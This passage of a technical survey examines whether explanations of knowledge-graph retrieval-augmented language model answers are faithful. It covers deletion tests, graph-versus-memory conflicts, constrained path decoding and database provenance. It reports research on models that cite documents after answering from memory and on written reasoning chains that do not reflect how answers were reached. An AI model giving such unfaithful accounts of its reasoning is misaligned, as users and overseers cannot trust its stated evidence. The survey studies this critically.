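As with corrupted graphs, a model may react to how unusual an input looks with parts removed instead of to the missing facts. *GInX-Eval* (2023) raises this objection for graph networks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs with changes of that kind.

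The problem is more serious for some systems than others. Knowledge-enhanced classifiers train on subgraphs of many sizes, so they should handle one missing triple among hundreds. KGRAG-Ex is more vulnerable, because removing a node can leave an unfinished statement such as "pulmonary hypoplasia is risk factor for."

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the method of removal matters for text. They tested seven language models on four English tasks, keeping the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest. They either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, which keeps the text the same length. They calculated how often the kept tokens preserved more of the prediction than random tokens did. For Llama-3.2 on a test of logical relations between sentences, explanations from attention beat random tokens 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement.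 For Qwen, they did so about 77% of the time under both, which is much better evidence that the explanations identify tokens that matter to the prediction.

One possible remedy is to fine-tune the model on altered inputs before testing it. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one in use. They recommend using at least two removal methods and reporting any disagreement between them as uncertainty. For a subgraph, a researcher could delete a triple in one test and replace it with a triple from another question's subgraph in the next.

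### Facts that work together

Leave-one-out scores can also mislead when one fact is useless without another. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, provide a striking example. They replaced G-Retriever's graph encoder with one whose output is an exact sum of contributions from individual nodes. The contribution of node $j$ is

$$c_j = f(\mathbf{x}_j)\sum_i \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\,\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right),$$

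where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the node's vector, $d_{ij}$ is its distance from node $i$ in the subgraph, $n_{ij}$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$, and $f$ and $\rho$ are learned functions.

Keeping only the highest-scoring nodes can lower accuracy, even though the scores involve no estimation. When Kor Sade and colleagues gave the language model only the top 25 nodes on biomedical questions, the share of questions with a correct first answer fell from 29.3% to 21.2%, a relative loss of 27.6%. With smaller subgraphs, built from the immediate neighbours of the starting nodes, the loss was about 10%. They found that the top nodes were poorly connected to each other and that low-scoring nodes, such as drug classes, linked them. They conclude that these links matter for questions that require several steps.

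The formula's exact breakdown of one output doesn't predict the effect of deleting a node. If $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is close to zero, node $j$ contributes almost nothing itself, but removing it can still change the output. The removal can lengthen the paths between other nodes, which changes their distances and therefore their contributions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the links themselves, because it discarded every node outside the top 25, and some of those may have been correct answers. A better comparison would remove only the linking nodes in one run and an equal number of other low-scoring nodes in another. The scores also describe only the graph encoder, while the language model receives the subgraph as text too. Di Francesco and colleagues found that G-Retriever's graph tokens had little effect on its answers, so even exact scores for the encoder may explain little of the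 whole system's behavior.

### Random variation and cost

Large language models often choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change when the input doesn't. Suppose that rerunning the same prompt gives a different option 5% of the time. In 20 independent runs, roughly the number of calls that KGRAG-Ex makes, the chance of at least one accidental change is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

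If the answer changed by chance after an irrelevant node was removed, the system would present that node as influential. Free-text answers are even more likely to vary, and a change in phrasing alone may lower XGRAG's similarity score. Neither paper describes running the unaltered prompt several times as a control.

Such a control would be easy to add. A developer can also set the model to always output the most probable next word, though a trivial change to the prompt may still switch the answer when two answers are almost equally probable. Measuring the probability of the original answer is better when that probability is available. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead measures how much of the original output survives a removal. Only a limited amount was lost under every explanation method it tested, because a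 model can generate plausible text from memory. A small effect may therefore mean that the model had already learned the fact.

For a subgraph of 200 nodes, removing each node once takes 200 runs, and removing every pair, which would reveal simple redundancies, takes 19,900. Basu and Chakraborty's method includes a comparison with random selections, which multiplies the computation by 50. Li and colleagues chose the retrieval system LightRAG because it uses fewer than 100 tokens to retrieve information for one query, while the original GraphRAG program uses about 610,000. The cost of this computation matters less for an audit of a few disputed answers than for a system that explains every answer.

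### Testing the measures themselves

Raw comprehensiveness scores can be high for poor explanations, because removing almost anything may damage the output. Basu and Chakraborty compared ERASER's measures with their own in 120 tests of models' step-by-step reasoning. The two approaches disagreed on comprehensiveness 44% of the time, and in 92% of those cases only ERASER's score was favourable. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on CommonsenseQA, comprehensiveness was 0.95, but the selected steps beat random ones only 19% of the time. In the deletion tests from the earlier experiments on text, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method did worse than random selection.

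The same check would be valuable for subgraphs. If removing the five displayed triples lowers confidence by 30 points, we need to know how much removing five others changes it. The comparison should also remove equal amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that common measures can be unfair when explanation methods lead to different amounts of loss, and corrects for the expected loss. Neither KGRAG-Ex's comparison of nodes, edges and triples nor XGRAG's comparison of nodes and edges makes this correction.

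Another way to test a measure is to apply it to explanations known to be unfaithful. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues did this with the irrelevant explanations they had planted in graph networks. A test that removes the explanation, much like comprehensiveness, rejected only 4% to 5% of them on molecular graphs. A test that keeps only the explanation, much like sufficiency, rejected 65% to 93% on images of digits but 8% to 51% on short texts.

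Comprehensiveness fails here because the classifier in the paper's coloured-graph example depends on the green or violet node as a signal. Removing that node may well change the prediction, even though its colour was never the reason for the prediction. The paper's own test, EST, caught more of these cases, but it can't detect an explanation that mixes relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests measures of how faithful ordinary-language explanations are by checking how often they score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. Measures with continuous scores did better than those with only two possible results. If this also holds for subgraphs, KGRAG-Ex loses useful information by recording only whether the selected option changed.

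### Influence without an account of use

Even a perfect deletion test would show only that a fact influenced the answer, not how. Basu and Chakraborty describe their method as a test of behaviour, and say that explaining the mechanism would require examining the model's internal representations. For instance, a deletion test on the Graph Soft Counter could correctly identify (produce, AtLocation, market) as influential, even though the counter registers only the type of edge.

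Substitution can narrow down the possibilities. If the answer stays the same when "piano" replaces "produce" but changes when Antonym replaces AtLocation, the model probably depends on the relation rather than the concept. XGRAG includes one substitution, replacing an entity's name with a synonym. A model that uses a fact's meaning should still give an equivalent answer, so a large change in the answer would suggest the model depends on the exact wording. Li and colleagues instead treat the change as another measure of the entity's importance and score it against the same similarity-based reference.

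## Whether large language models answer from the supplied graph or from memory

A large language model may have already learned the fact that a retriever adds to its prompt. Given the triple (Germany, capital, Berlin) and a question about the capital of Germany, the model will answer "Berlin" whether it uses the triple or its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training. The triple looks like a good explanation in either case because it supports the correct answer. Removing the triple, as KGRAG-Ex and XGRAG do, may not change the answer, because the model can still produce it from memory. Many researchers therefore supply a graph that contradicts the model's memory and check which of the two the answer matches.

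### The conflict test

*That's Deprecated!* (2025), which concerns models that write computer code, puts the test in a general form. The answer that a model $M$ gives to a question $q$ without any context represents its parametric knowledge:

$$y_{\text{PK}} = M(q).$$

The researcher then writes a context $c'$ that contradicts this answer and records the model's new answer, $y' = M(c', q)$, which can match the model's memory, the context or neither.

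*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes ConflictKG, a dataset of conflicts between a model's memory and a subgraph that contains a false triple. Its builders took a triple that contained the answer and replaced its tail with a similar entity of the same type, so (Germany, capital, Berlin) might become (Germany, capital, Hamburg). The similarity matters because a model could reject (Germany, capital, piano) without knowing anything about Germany.

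Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without a graph and gets 600 right. It then answers them all again with a false triple in each subgraph. The counts in this table are invented.

| Answer without a graph | Follows the false triple | Repeats the earlier answer | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 330 | 210 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong | 300 | 40 | 60 | 400 |

The model follows the graph on 55% of the questions it could already answer and on 75% of the others. If it also gets 950 questions right with the unaltered graph, a user would see a supporting triple beside almost every right answer. But on 210 of the questions, the model gives the right answer even when the triple is altered to contradict that answer.

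The "neither" column is harder to interpret because the model may have declined to answer or the conflict may have led it to a third answer. Some answers would also change by chance, so the researcher should rerun the questions with the unaltered graph as a control.

### How often answers follow an altered graph

Dell'Oro ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, using WebQSP, a set of questions that come with subgraphs. GPT-4.1-nano answered 1,462 questions and the larger GPT-4.1 answered 86. Dell'Oro replaced the correct answer everywhere in the subgraph instead of changing one triple, which kept the graph internally consistent.

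The alterations came in four degrees. For names and places, a language model wrote slight, significant and comical variations, and the fourth was a meaningless string of eight characters. Years were shifted by 3, 30 or 100.

Dell'Oro tested two systems that find paths in the graph and pass them to GPT-4.1. In RoG, a smaller language model proposes sequences of relations and a program looks up the matching paths. In GCR, the smaller model writes the paths itself but can write only those that exist in the graph.

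The table covers questions that GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-nano had answered correctly without a graph and for which the system found a path to the altered answer. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that followed the graph, and the second is the percentage that matched the original answer.

| Alteration | GPT-4.1-nano, GCR | GPT-4.1-nano, RoG | GPT-4.1, GCR | GPT-4.1, RoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
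| Slight | 72 / 11 | 57 / 26 | 72 / 11 | 53 / 30 |
| Significant | 59 / 13 | 46 / 24 | 76 / 5 | 49 / 31 |
| Comical | 69 / 12 | 50 / 31 | 73 / 13 | 51 / 29 |
| Meaningless string | 28 / 28 | 8 / 50 | 50 / 17 | 16 / 67 |

With the unaltered graph, GPT-4.1 and RoG answered 98% of such questions correctly, so nearly every answer agreed with the graph. When the graph was slightly altered, agreement fell to 53%, even though Dell'Oro's prompts told the model to rely on the supplied information. In 30% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the true answer although the path led to a different one.

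Answers followed GCR's paths more often than they followed RoG's. One possible reason is that GCR's prompt also contains answers proposed by the smaller model, which GPT-4.1 can copy without deriving them from a path. In that case, copying would account for part of the higher rate.

The percentages for GPT-4.1 are rough because it answered so few questions. The 95% confidence interval for its 53% runs from 40% to 66%. The division between known and unknown questions is also unreliable. Dell'Oro checked 100 answers that were given without a graph and marked wrong, and found that 44 were valid but missing from the dataset.

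### The amount of corruption

Meaningless strings had by far the largest effect in Dell'Oro's test, but comical alterations did no more harm than significant ones, so distance from the truth isn't the only factor. Similarly, *Task Matters* (2025) found that models given text passages were more likely to follow their memory when a passage was less plausible. Conflict between the passage and memory also affected newer models, lowering GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 31 points on questions that required knowledge from the passage.

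Another way to corrupt the supplied material is to make more of it false. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 switched away from correct answers more often as the share of misleading text rose, and Llama-3.1 was more sensitive. These results are compatible with Dell'Oro's, since a model may keep its answer when given one absurd statement but change it when given several plausible ones.

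The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes studies with conflicting results on whether models favour their context or their memory. It cites a finding that models readily accept a coherent passage when it is the only evidence, but favour their memory when the prompt contains evidence on both sides. This could explain some of the conflicting results. A retrieved subgraph often contains many triples about the same entities, and a false triple may contradict some of them. How often a model follows the graph could therefore depend on which other triples the retriever includes.

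### False facts and refusals

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a benchmark called GRACE from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Each question comes with four versions of its subgraph:

- the original
- a version without one fact needed to reach the answer
- a version in which the facts lead to a wrong answer
- a version that contains both the right and the wrong facts

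Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B received a prompt that let them use their own knowledge. On questions they could answer without a graph, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0% when the graph led to a wrong answer. The false graph therefore had a strong influence, but accuracy alone doesn't show how often the models accepted a false triple and how often they declined to answer. Llama gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of these cases and declined to answer in about 68%.

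The knowledge was still available to the models. Pham Van and Tran built a system that has the model write notes from memory about the facts in the graph before it answers. A separate program estimates how reliable each note is, and another selects the final answer or declines to give one. With this system, Qwen answered 67.0% of the same cases correctly and Llama 32.2%.

The system also reports information from the graph and information from the model's memory in two separate statements. This is more informative than a subgraph alone, because a user can see when the two disagree. But the model generates the statement about its own memory, and that statement could be unfaithful.

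The method of choosing words matters as well. Contrastive decoding computes a score $\ell$ for each possible next word with and without the graph, and exaggerates the difference:

$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{graph}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{no graph}}.$$

A fixed $\alpha$ raised Llama's wrong answers from 19.9% to 47.9% in the cases above. AdaCAD, which increases $\alpha$ when the two sets of predictions differ more, raised them to 69.7%. Both methods mostly turned refusals into wrong answers. How much the answers depend on the graph can thus vary widely, even with the same model and subgraph.

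### The effect of instructions

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 125 Wikidata questions. A strict prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts and to cite the triples they used, while a permissive one let them add their own knowledge. Some prompts contained a 50-triple subgraph for the question, and others contained the subgraph for a different question. Answers were scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answers.

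| Graph in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (different wording) |

Testing models with a subgraph about another topic shows how much of the score can come from memory. It is not a full conflict test, because the subgraph doesn't contradict what the model knows. With the permissive prompt and an unrelated graph, models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with the unrelated graph (0.387) than without one (0.334), but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

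The score of 0.035 shows that models can withhold knowledge when told to. In a conflict test, a researcher therefore has to let the model answer from memory to find out what it knows. To measure the effect of a false triple, however, the researcher should use the same instruction with the true and the false graph.

Canedo discovered the problem in an earlier version of the experiment, where the correct graph appeared to lower the score on four-step questions by 0.338. The models had received the strict prompt with the graph but a looser one without it. When they received the strict prompt in both cases, the drop disappeared, and Canedo retracted the finding.

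Canedo also kept the triples that led to the answer and replaced all the others with triples from another question. This changed the score by only 0.003. The result was much the same on questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, so recall doesn't explain it. On average, more than half of the 50 triples were not needed to reach the answer, so displaying the whole subgraph would greatly overstate how many mattered.

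### When the graph and memory agree

If changing the triple changes the answer from "Berlin" to "Hamburg", the false triple influenced the answer "Hamburg", but the true triple may not have influenced the answer "Berlin". One model might copy its answer from the graph whenever it can. Another might recall an answer first and give it up only if the prompt contradicts it. Both would change their answers in this way, but only the first gets "Berlin" from the graph. This is the problem of redundant paths again, since both memory and the graph can lead to "Berlin".

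When a model keeps its answer despite a false triple, the reason is also unclear. It may have ignored the graph, or it may give weight only to triples that seem plausible. In the second case, a true triple could affect its answer even though a false one did not.

Questions that the model can't answer from memory are more informative. On questions that GPT-4.1-nano had failed without a graph, it answered correctly 84% of the time when GCR found a path to the correct answer, and 76% of the time when RoG did. The graph probably supplied most of these answers, though both figures overestimate its influence because some answers originally marked wrong were valid. Questions about private company records or invented facts would make a cleaner test, but the results would apply only to such questions, since the same model might rely on memory for well-known facts.

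The model's probabilities can reveal some effects of the graph even when the answer stays the same. AdaCAD sets $\alpha$ to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's predictions for the next word differ with and without the graph. Pham Van and Tran found that Llama's average divergence was 0.069 higher with a false graph than with the true one. In principle, a developer could calculate the divergence for every answer and warn the user when the graph had hardly changed the prediction.

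A low divergence still wouldn't show that the model ignored the triple, because a model that already predicted "Berlin" with near certainty could use the triple and make the same prediction. The divergence also doesn't indicate which source is right. With false graphs, it averaged 0.375 when Llama could answer from memory and 0.367 when it could not.

### Answers that combine both sources

Some questions require one fact from the prompt and another from memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to accept the false premise that Paris is in Italy but remember that the tower is in Paris.

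GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would be right half the time. One question was whether excessive rain helps cacti to grow, given the statement that excessive rain causes deserts to expand. When the supplied statement agreed with the models' knowledge, accuracy was at least 90%. It was between 60% and 75% when the statement added something new, and close to 50% when the statement contradicted that knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90% on new information but hardly helped with contradictions. This may be partly because a model can't always determine whether it should reason from a false statement or correct it.

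This seems to conflict with Dell'Oro's results, where answers followed slight alterations more than half the time. But Dell'Oro's prompts contained the altered answer, so the model only had to copy it, while Yamin and colleagues' questions require the model to work out a consequence. An altered triple may therefore override memory on a direct question without changing the model's conclusions about related facts.

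A subgraph also explains only part of an answer when the model combines it with facts from memory. If the graph contains the fact that Paris is in France, and the model uses its memory for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the graph will show only half of the reasoning.

*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests longer chains. Each question requires a table, a text and a knowledge graph, and each source contains a false fact that connects it to the next. A model relying on memory would usually fail to follow the chain. The table gives the average accuracy of final answers and of the written reasoning, in per cent, for four of the 14 models.

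| Model | Final answer | Reasoning chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2 | 65.1 |
| o3 | 85.0 | 79.9 |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 52.5 |

The models' high scores for final answers are good evidence that they used the supplied facts, but all 14 scored lower on their reasoning chains. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named a wrong intermediate entity and still reached the right answer, so its written steps can't be a complete account of how it got there. Grok's low score may partly reflect how it wrote out its steps, because the measure compares the entities in its chain with those in the reference.

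### Citations that come after the answer

Some systems have the model cite the sources of its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalisation for answering from memory and then finding a document to cite. For example, a model that knows the capital of Germany could answer "Berlin", then search the prompt for the word and cite whatever document contains it.

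They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to cite documents. It answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, with five Wikipedia passages in each prompt. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model wrote an answer with citations.
2. Wallat and colleagues selected a cited statement, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
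3. They added these words to the end of a different document, where they had no factual context.
4. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered document for the same statement.

The model repeated the statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered document 12% of the time (116 of 936 cases) if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

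The abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure comes from documents that Wallat and colleagues had altered to attract citations, specifically the type that attracted the most, so it is not the rate in ordinary use. The test also can't show that the answer came from memory, because the document that originally supported the statement apparently stayed in the prompt. The model could have taken the answer from there and then added a careless second citation.

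The results are still strong evidence that Command R+ often cites documents because they contain matching words. This is unsurprising because the model first selects documents to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes a version with them. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and would need to examine its internal states to confirm their interpretation.

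The percentages shouldn't be applied to triples. A triple is a complete statement, so adding a stray phrase to it, as one can at the end of a passage, would produce an obvious error. But the same behaviour could take another form. Many triples in a subgraph share an entity, so a model that matches words might support "Berlin" with (Berlin, twinned with, Paris) instead of (Germany, capital, Berlin). A graph version of the experiment could add such triples and count how often the model cites them. Software could check support more easily in a triple than in a passage, because the relation is explicit.

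Canedo used a simpler measure, called "evidence faithfulness", which is the share of cited triples that were in the prompt. It was 0.914 with the ordinary subgraph. This measure helps detect invented evidence, but a post-rationalised citation would still pass because the cited triple is in the prompt.

The score fell to 0.888 when unrelated triples replaced those around the answer path. Canedo attributes this to models citing irrelevant triples, but an irrelevant triple in the prompt would still count as a match. It seems more likely that the models sometimes cited facts no longer in the prompt, which they may have known from training.

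### Attention and alignment inside GraphRAG models

Researchers can also look for signs of graph use inside the model. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) defined two measures and compared them with the model's errors, which they call hallucinations.

The Path Reliance Degree (PRD) measures how much attention the answer gives to the shortest path between the question's entities and the correct answer. Let $p$ be the share of the attention that falls on the triples of that path, averaged over all answer tokens, attention heads and layers. The remaining share, $1 - p$, falls on all other tokens, and the PRD is the difference between the two:

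$$\text{PRD} = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1.$$

A PRD of 1 means that all the attention is on the path, and −1 means that none of it is.

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) compares the model's internal vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ for each of the $T$ answer tokens with vectors $\mathbf{g}_i$ for the triples on the path and related ones nearby. It takes the closest match for each token and averages the results:

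$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i \cos(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{g}_i).$$

Li and colleagues calculated both measures for 5,000 answers by Llama-2-7B to film questions that each require a single fact. Wrong answers had a slightly higher PRD on average and a clearly lower SAS. The table splits the answers at the median of each measure and gives the share of wrong answers in each group.

| | High SAS | Low SAS |
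|---|---|---|
| High PRD | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low PRD | 5.0% | 22.2% |

They interpret a high PRD as over-reliance on a shortcut. But in a single-fact question, the shortest path is normally the fact that answers it, so the model should attend to that path. The table doesn't consistently support their interpretation either. Among answers with a low SAS, those with a high PRD were wrong half as often as those with a low PRD.

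SAS may be linked to correct answers simply because a correct answer shares wording with the correct triple. If the model answers "2001" and the correct triple contains "2001", their vectors are likely to be similar whether the year came from the prompt or from the model's memory. A high SAS is therefore weak evidence that the model used the triple.

All of these results are correlations. Li and colleagues write that single-fact questions let them establish causal relationships, but they never changed the attention or the internal vectors to see whether the answer changed.

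They also trained a program to detect wrong answers. For Llama-2, its AUC was 0.55 with PRD alone (guessing gives 0.5), 0.63 with SAS alone and 0.66 with both. The AUC rose to 0.83 only after they added six features of the output text, including its length and the number of commas. About half of the improvement over guessing came from these features, which don't measure how the model used the graph. A deployed system also couldn't calculate PRD or SAS for a new question, because finding the path they rely on requires the correct answer.

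### Changing a model's internal activity

Activation patching provides causal evidence. A researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies its internal activity at one layer and token from the first run into the second (*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, 2026). If the second answer changes to match the first, the copied activity carried information that determined the answer. In tests on simple sentences about who saw whom, copying changed the answer at the subject of the sentence in early layers and at the final token in later ones.

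Researchers have studied conflicts between text and memory by looking inside the models. According to Pham Van and Tran, Ortu and colleagues traced such conflicts to competition between a mechanism that recalls facts and one that copies them from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found both the text's answer and the remembered answer represented inside a model, even when it output only one. *ParamMute* (2025) suppresses the feed-forward layers most closely tied to stored knowledge to make answers depend more on retrieved text.

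Researchers have done much less work of this kind on triples. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies of how models internally use retrieved material concentrated on text and overlooked graph input. The closest experiment on graphs is probably Di Francesco and colleagues' swap of G-Retriever's graph tokens, but those tokens are separate from the triples the model reads as text.

The same methods could address cases where the graph and memory agree. For the question about Germany, a researcher could keep the true triple in the prompt but block the attention that carries its information to the answer. In a second run, the researcher could leave the triple accessible and suppress the layers that recall the capital. If the model answered "Berlin" only in the first run, it was relying on memory. If it did so only in the second, that would point to the graph. If it answered "Berlin" in both,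 either source was enough, and it would be wrong to present the triple as the sole reason for the answer.

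## Systems in which the graph determines the answer

When a language model can answer from memory, researchers have to test whether it used the graph. Some developers avoid part of this problem by limiting what the model may do. In the loosest designs, the model plans or writes paths through the graph but still writes the answer itself. In the strictest, it writes only a database query, and the database computes the answer and records the facts that produced it.

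### Planning a path before answering

RoG, one of the two systems Dell'Oro tested, is a loose design. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Reasoning on Graphs* and describe its reasoning as faithful and interpretable. In their version, a fine-tuned Llama-2 model proposes three sequences of relations for each question, then writes the answer from the matching paths in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph.

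If the paths alone determined the answer, a program could skip the last step and return whatever lies at the end of each path. Luo, Li and colleagues tried this on WebQSP and on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a harder question set. The results are percentages.

| Version of RoG | WebQSP precision | WebQSP recall | WebQSP F1 | CWQ precision | CWQ recall | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths and language model | 74.8 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
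| End of every path | 46.9 | 79.9 | 49.6 | 18.9 | 67.9 | 22.3 |
| Language model without paths | 57.3 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 35.4 | 34.8 | 33.8 |

The paths help the language model, but precision on CWQ is only 18.9% without the final step. The model therefore has to reject many wrong answers, and the paths don't show how it does so.

In one example, the question is which stadium is home to the team that won the 1946 World Series. Two paths lead from the series through the St. Louis Cardinals, one to Busch Stadium and the other to Roger Dean Stadium. Both paths have the same relations, so they give no reason to prefer either stadium. RoG gives the expected answer, Busch Stadium, and cites the path that leads there. It may have chosen Busch Stadium because it learned in training that the Cardinals play there.

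### Writing only paths that exist

GCR, the other system that Dell'Oro tested, restricts the words a model can use when it writes a path. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*. A program collects all paths of up to two steps from the question's entities, splits them into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, where paths with the same beginning share a branch. At each point, the model can choose only a token that continues a stored path. For a question $q$, a path with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and an answer $a$, the model's score is

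$$P(a \mid q, w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\; C(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the token continues a stored path and 0 otherwise.

The constraint $C$ applies only to the path. The model then writes a provisional answer, and GCR gives ten paths with their provisional answers to a second language model, which writes the final answer. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, the constraint covers neither the provisional answers nor the final one.

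GCR gave at least one correct answer to 92.6% of WebQSP questions with ChatGPT as the second model, and to 75.8% of CWQ questions with GPT-4o-mini. For every correct answer, the path given as its explanation existed in the graph. Without the constraint, only 48.1% of correct answers on CWQ had such a path, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. This suggests that many of the CWQ answers didn't depend on having a valid path.

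One of the paper's examples supports this interpretation. When asked where JaMarcus Russell is from, the unconstrained model wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer contradicts the path, so it probably came from parametric knowledge. With the constraint, the path leads to Mobile and the explanation looks right, but the model may still have recalled the answer.

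A valid path can also fail to express what the question asks. When asked for Niall Ferguson's wife, GCR goes from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right and every triple is in the graph, but having a child with someone doesn't make that person a spouse, and the same relations also lead back to Ferguson. Training may encourage such paths, because both RoG and GCR are trained on the shortest paths between the question's entities and the known answer, regardless of what those paths mean.

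Newer systems build paths more carefully but usually leave the answer to a language model. Decoding on Graph (Liu, Chen and colleagues) updates the permitted paths as the model generates text. *ProgRAG* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits a question into smaller ones and extends the path as it answers each.

Park and colleagues also separate the failures of earlier systems into retrieval errors, where the evidence doesn't contain the answer, and reasoning errors, where it does but the language model gives a different answer. SubgraphRAG, which retrieves 100 triples, reduced retrieval errors but still made many reasoning errors. In those cases, a user would see a wrong answer beside a subgraph that contained the right one.

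### Running a chain of relations as a query

A system can avoid such reasoning errors by having a database follow the path and return the result. CCoR, from *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), does this when it can. A language model chooses the relations, and the system turns them into a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF knowledge graphs.

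Liu, Zhou and Wang use the example question "Which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar?" Two earlier systems, ToG and PoG, have a language model explore the graph one entity at a time. In this example, such a system keeps only three of the 97 winners and then relies on the language model's memory for the directors' nationality. CCoR follows one chain of relations from the award to its winners and their directors, and a second chain to check each director's nationality in the graph.

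If the second chain fails, the language model filters the candidates from memory, and if the first fails, it answers the whole question from memory. Liu, Zhou and Wang give an answer 1 point if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model has to select from the graph's results, and 0 if it comes from memory. With GPT-4.1-mini on CWQ, the average score out of 100 was 69.1 for CCoR, 37.1 for PoG and 30.3 for ToG.

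This score is better evidence than attention or citations because it depends on which part of the program produced the answer. But because it is an average, it doesn't show how much any one answer relied on the graph. A score of 69.1 could mean that 60% of the answers came entirely from the graph and another 18.2% partly from it. Users would learn more from a label on each answer.

### GraphRAGProv

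*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) removes the fallback. A language model builds the graph from text and writes a query, but only the database can return an answer. The system also keeps provenance, a record of which stored facts the database combined and how.

To build the graph, the model reads each paragraph and extracts triples. From "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director", it can extract (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese). It also quotes the words that support the head, relation and tail. The word "nationality" isn't in the sentence, so the relation is the model's interpretation, supported by the words "is a" and "Lebanese". An ordinary program then finds the exact position of each quotation in the paragraph. If it can't find a quotation, it prompts the model for a correction.

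The system gives every extracted triple an identifier linked to its source. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, the system keeps two copies with different identifiers, so a user can see that the fact has two sources.

The language model then reads the question and the graph and writes a SPARQL query. A program called NPCS rewrites the query so that the database returns both the answer and its provenance. For a question about the film *Kafr Kasem*, the database returns "Lebanese" and a record that multiplies the identifiers of two triples, which means the answer depends on both. A user can click on either triple to see the words it came from.

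### Calculating deletions from provenance

Provenance records use multiplication for facts that the database needed together and addition for alternative ways of reaching the same answer. Suppose that a query asks for the country of the Eiffel Tower, either directly or through its city, and that the graph contains three triples:

- $t_1$: (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris)
- $t_2$: (Paris, country, France)
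- $t_3$: (Eiffel Tower, country, France)

The provenance of the answer "France" is

$$t_1 \cdot t_2 + t_3.$$

Replacing each deleted triple with 0 and each remaining one with 1 shows the effect of a deletion. The database still returns "France" if the result is above zero.

| Deleted triples | Calculation | Does the database return "France"? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| $t_1$ | 0 × 1 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
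| $t_2$ | 1 × 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| $t_3$ | 1 × 1 + 0 = 1 | Yes |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 0 × 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| $t_1$ and $t_3$ | 0 × 1 + 0 = 0 | No |
| $t_2$ and $t_3$ | 1 × 0 + 0 = 0 | No |

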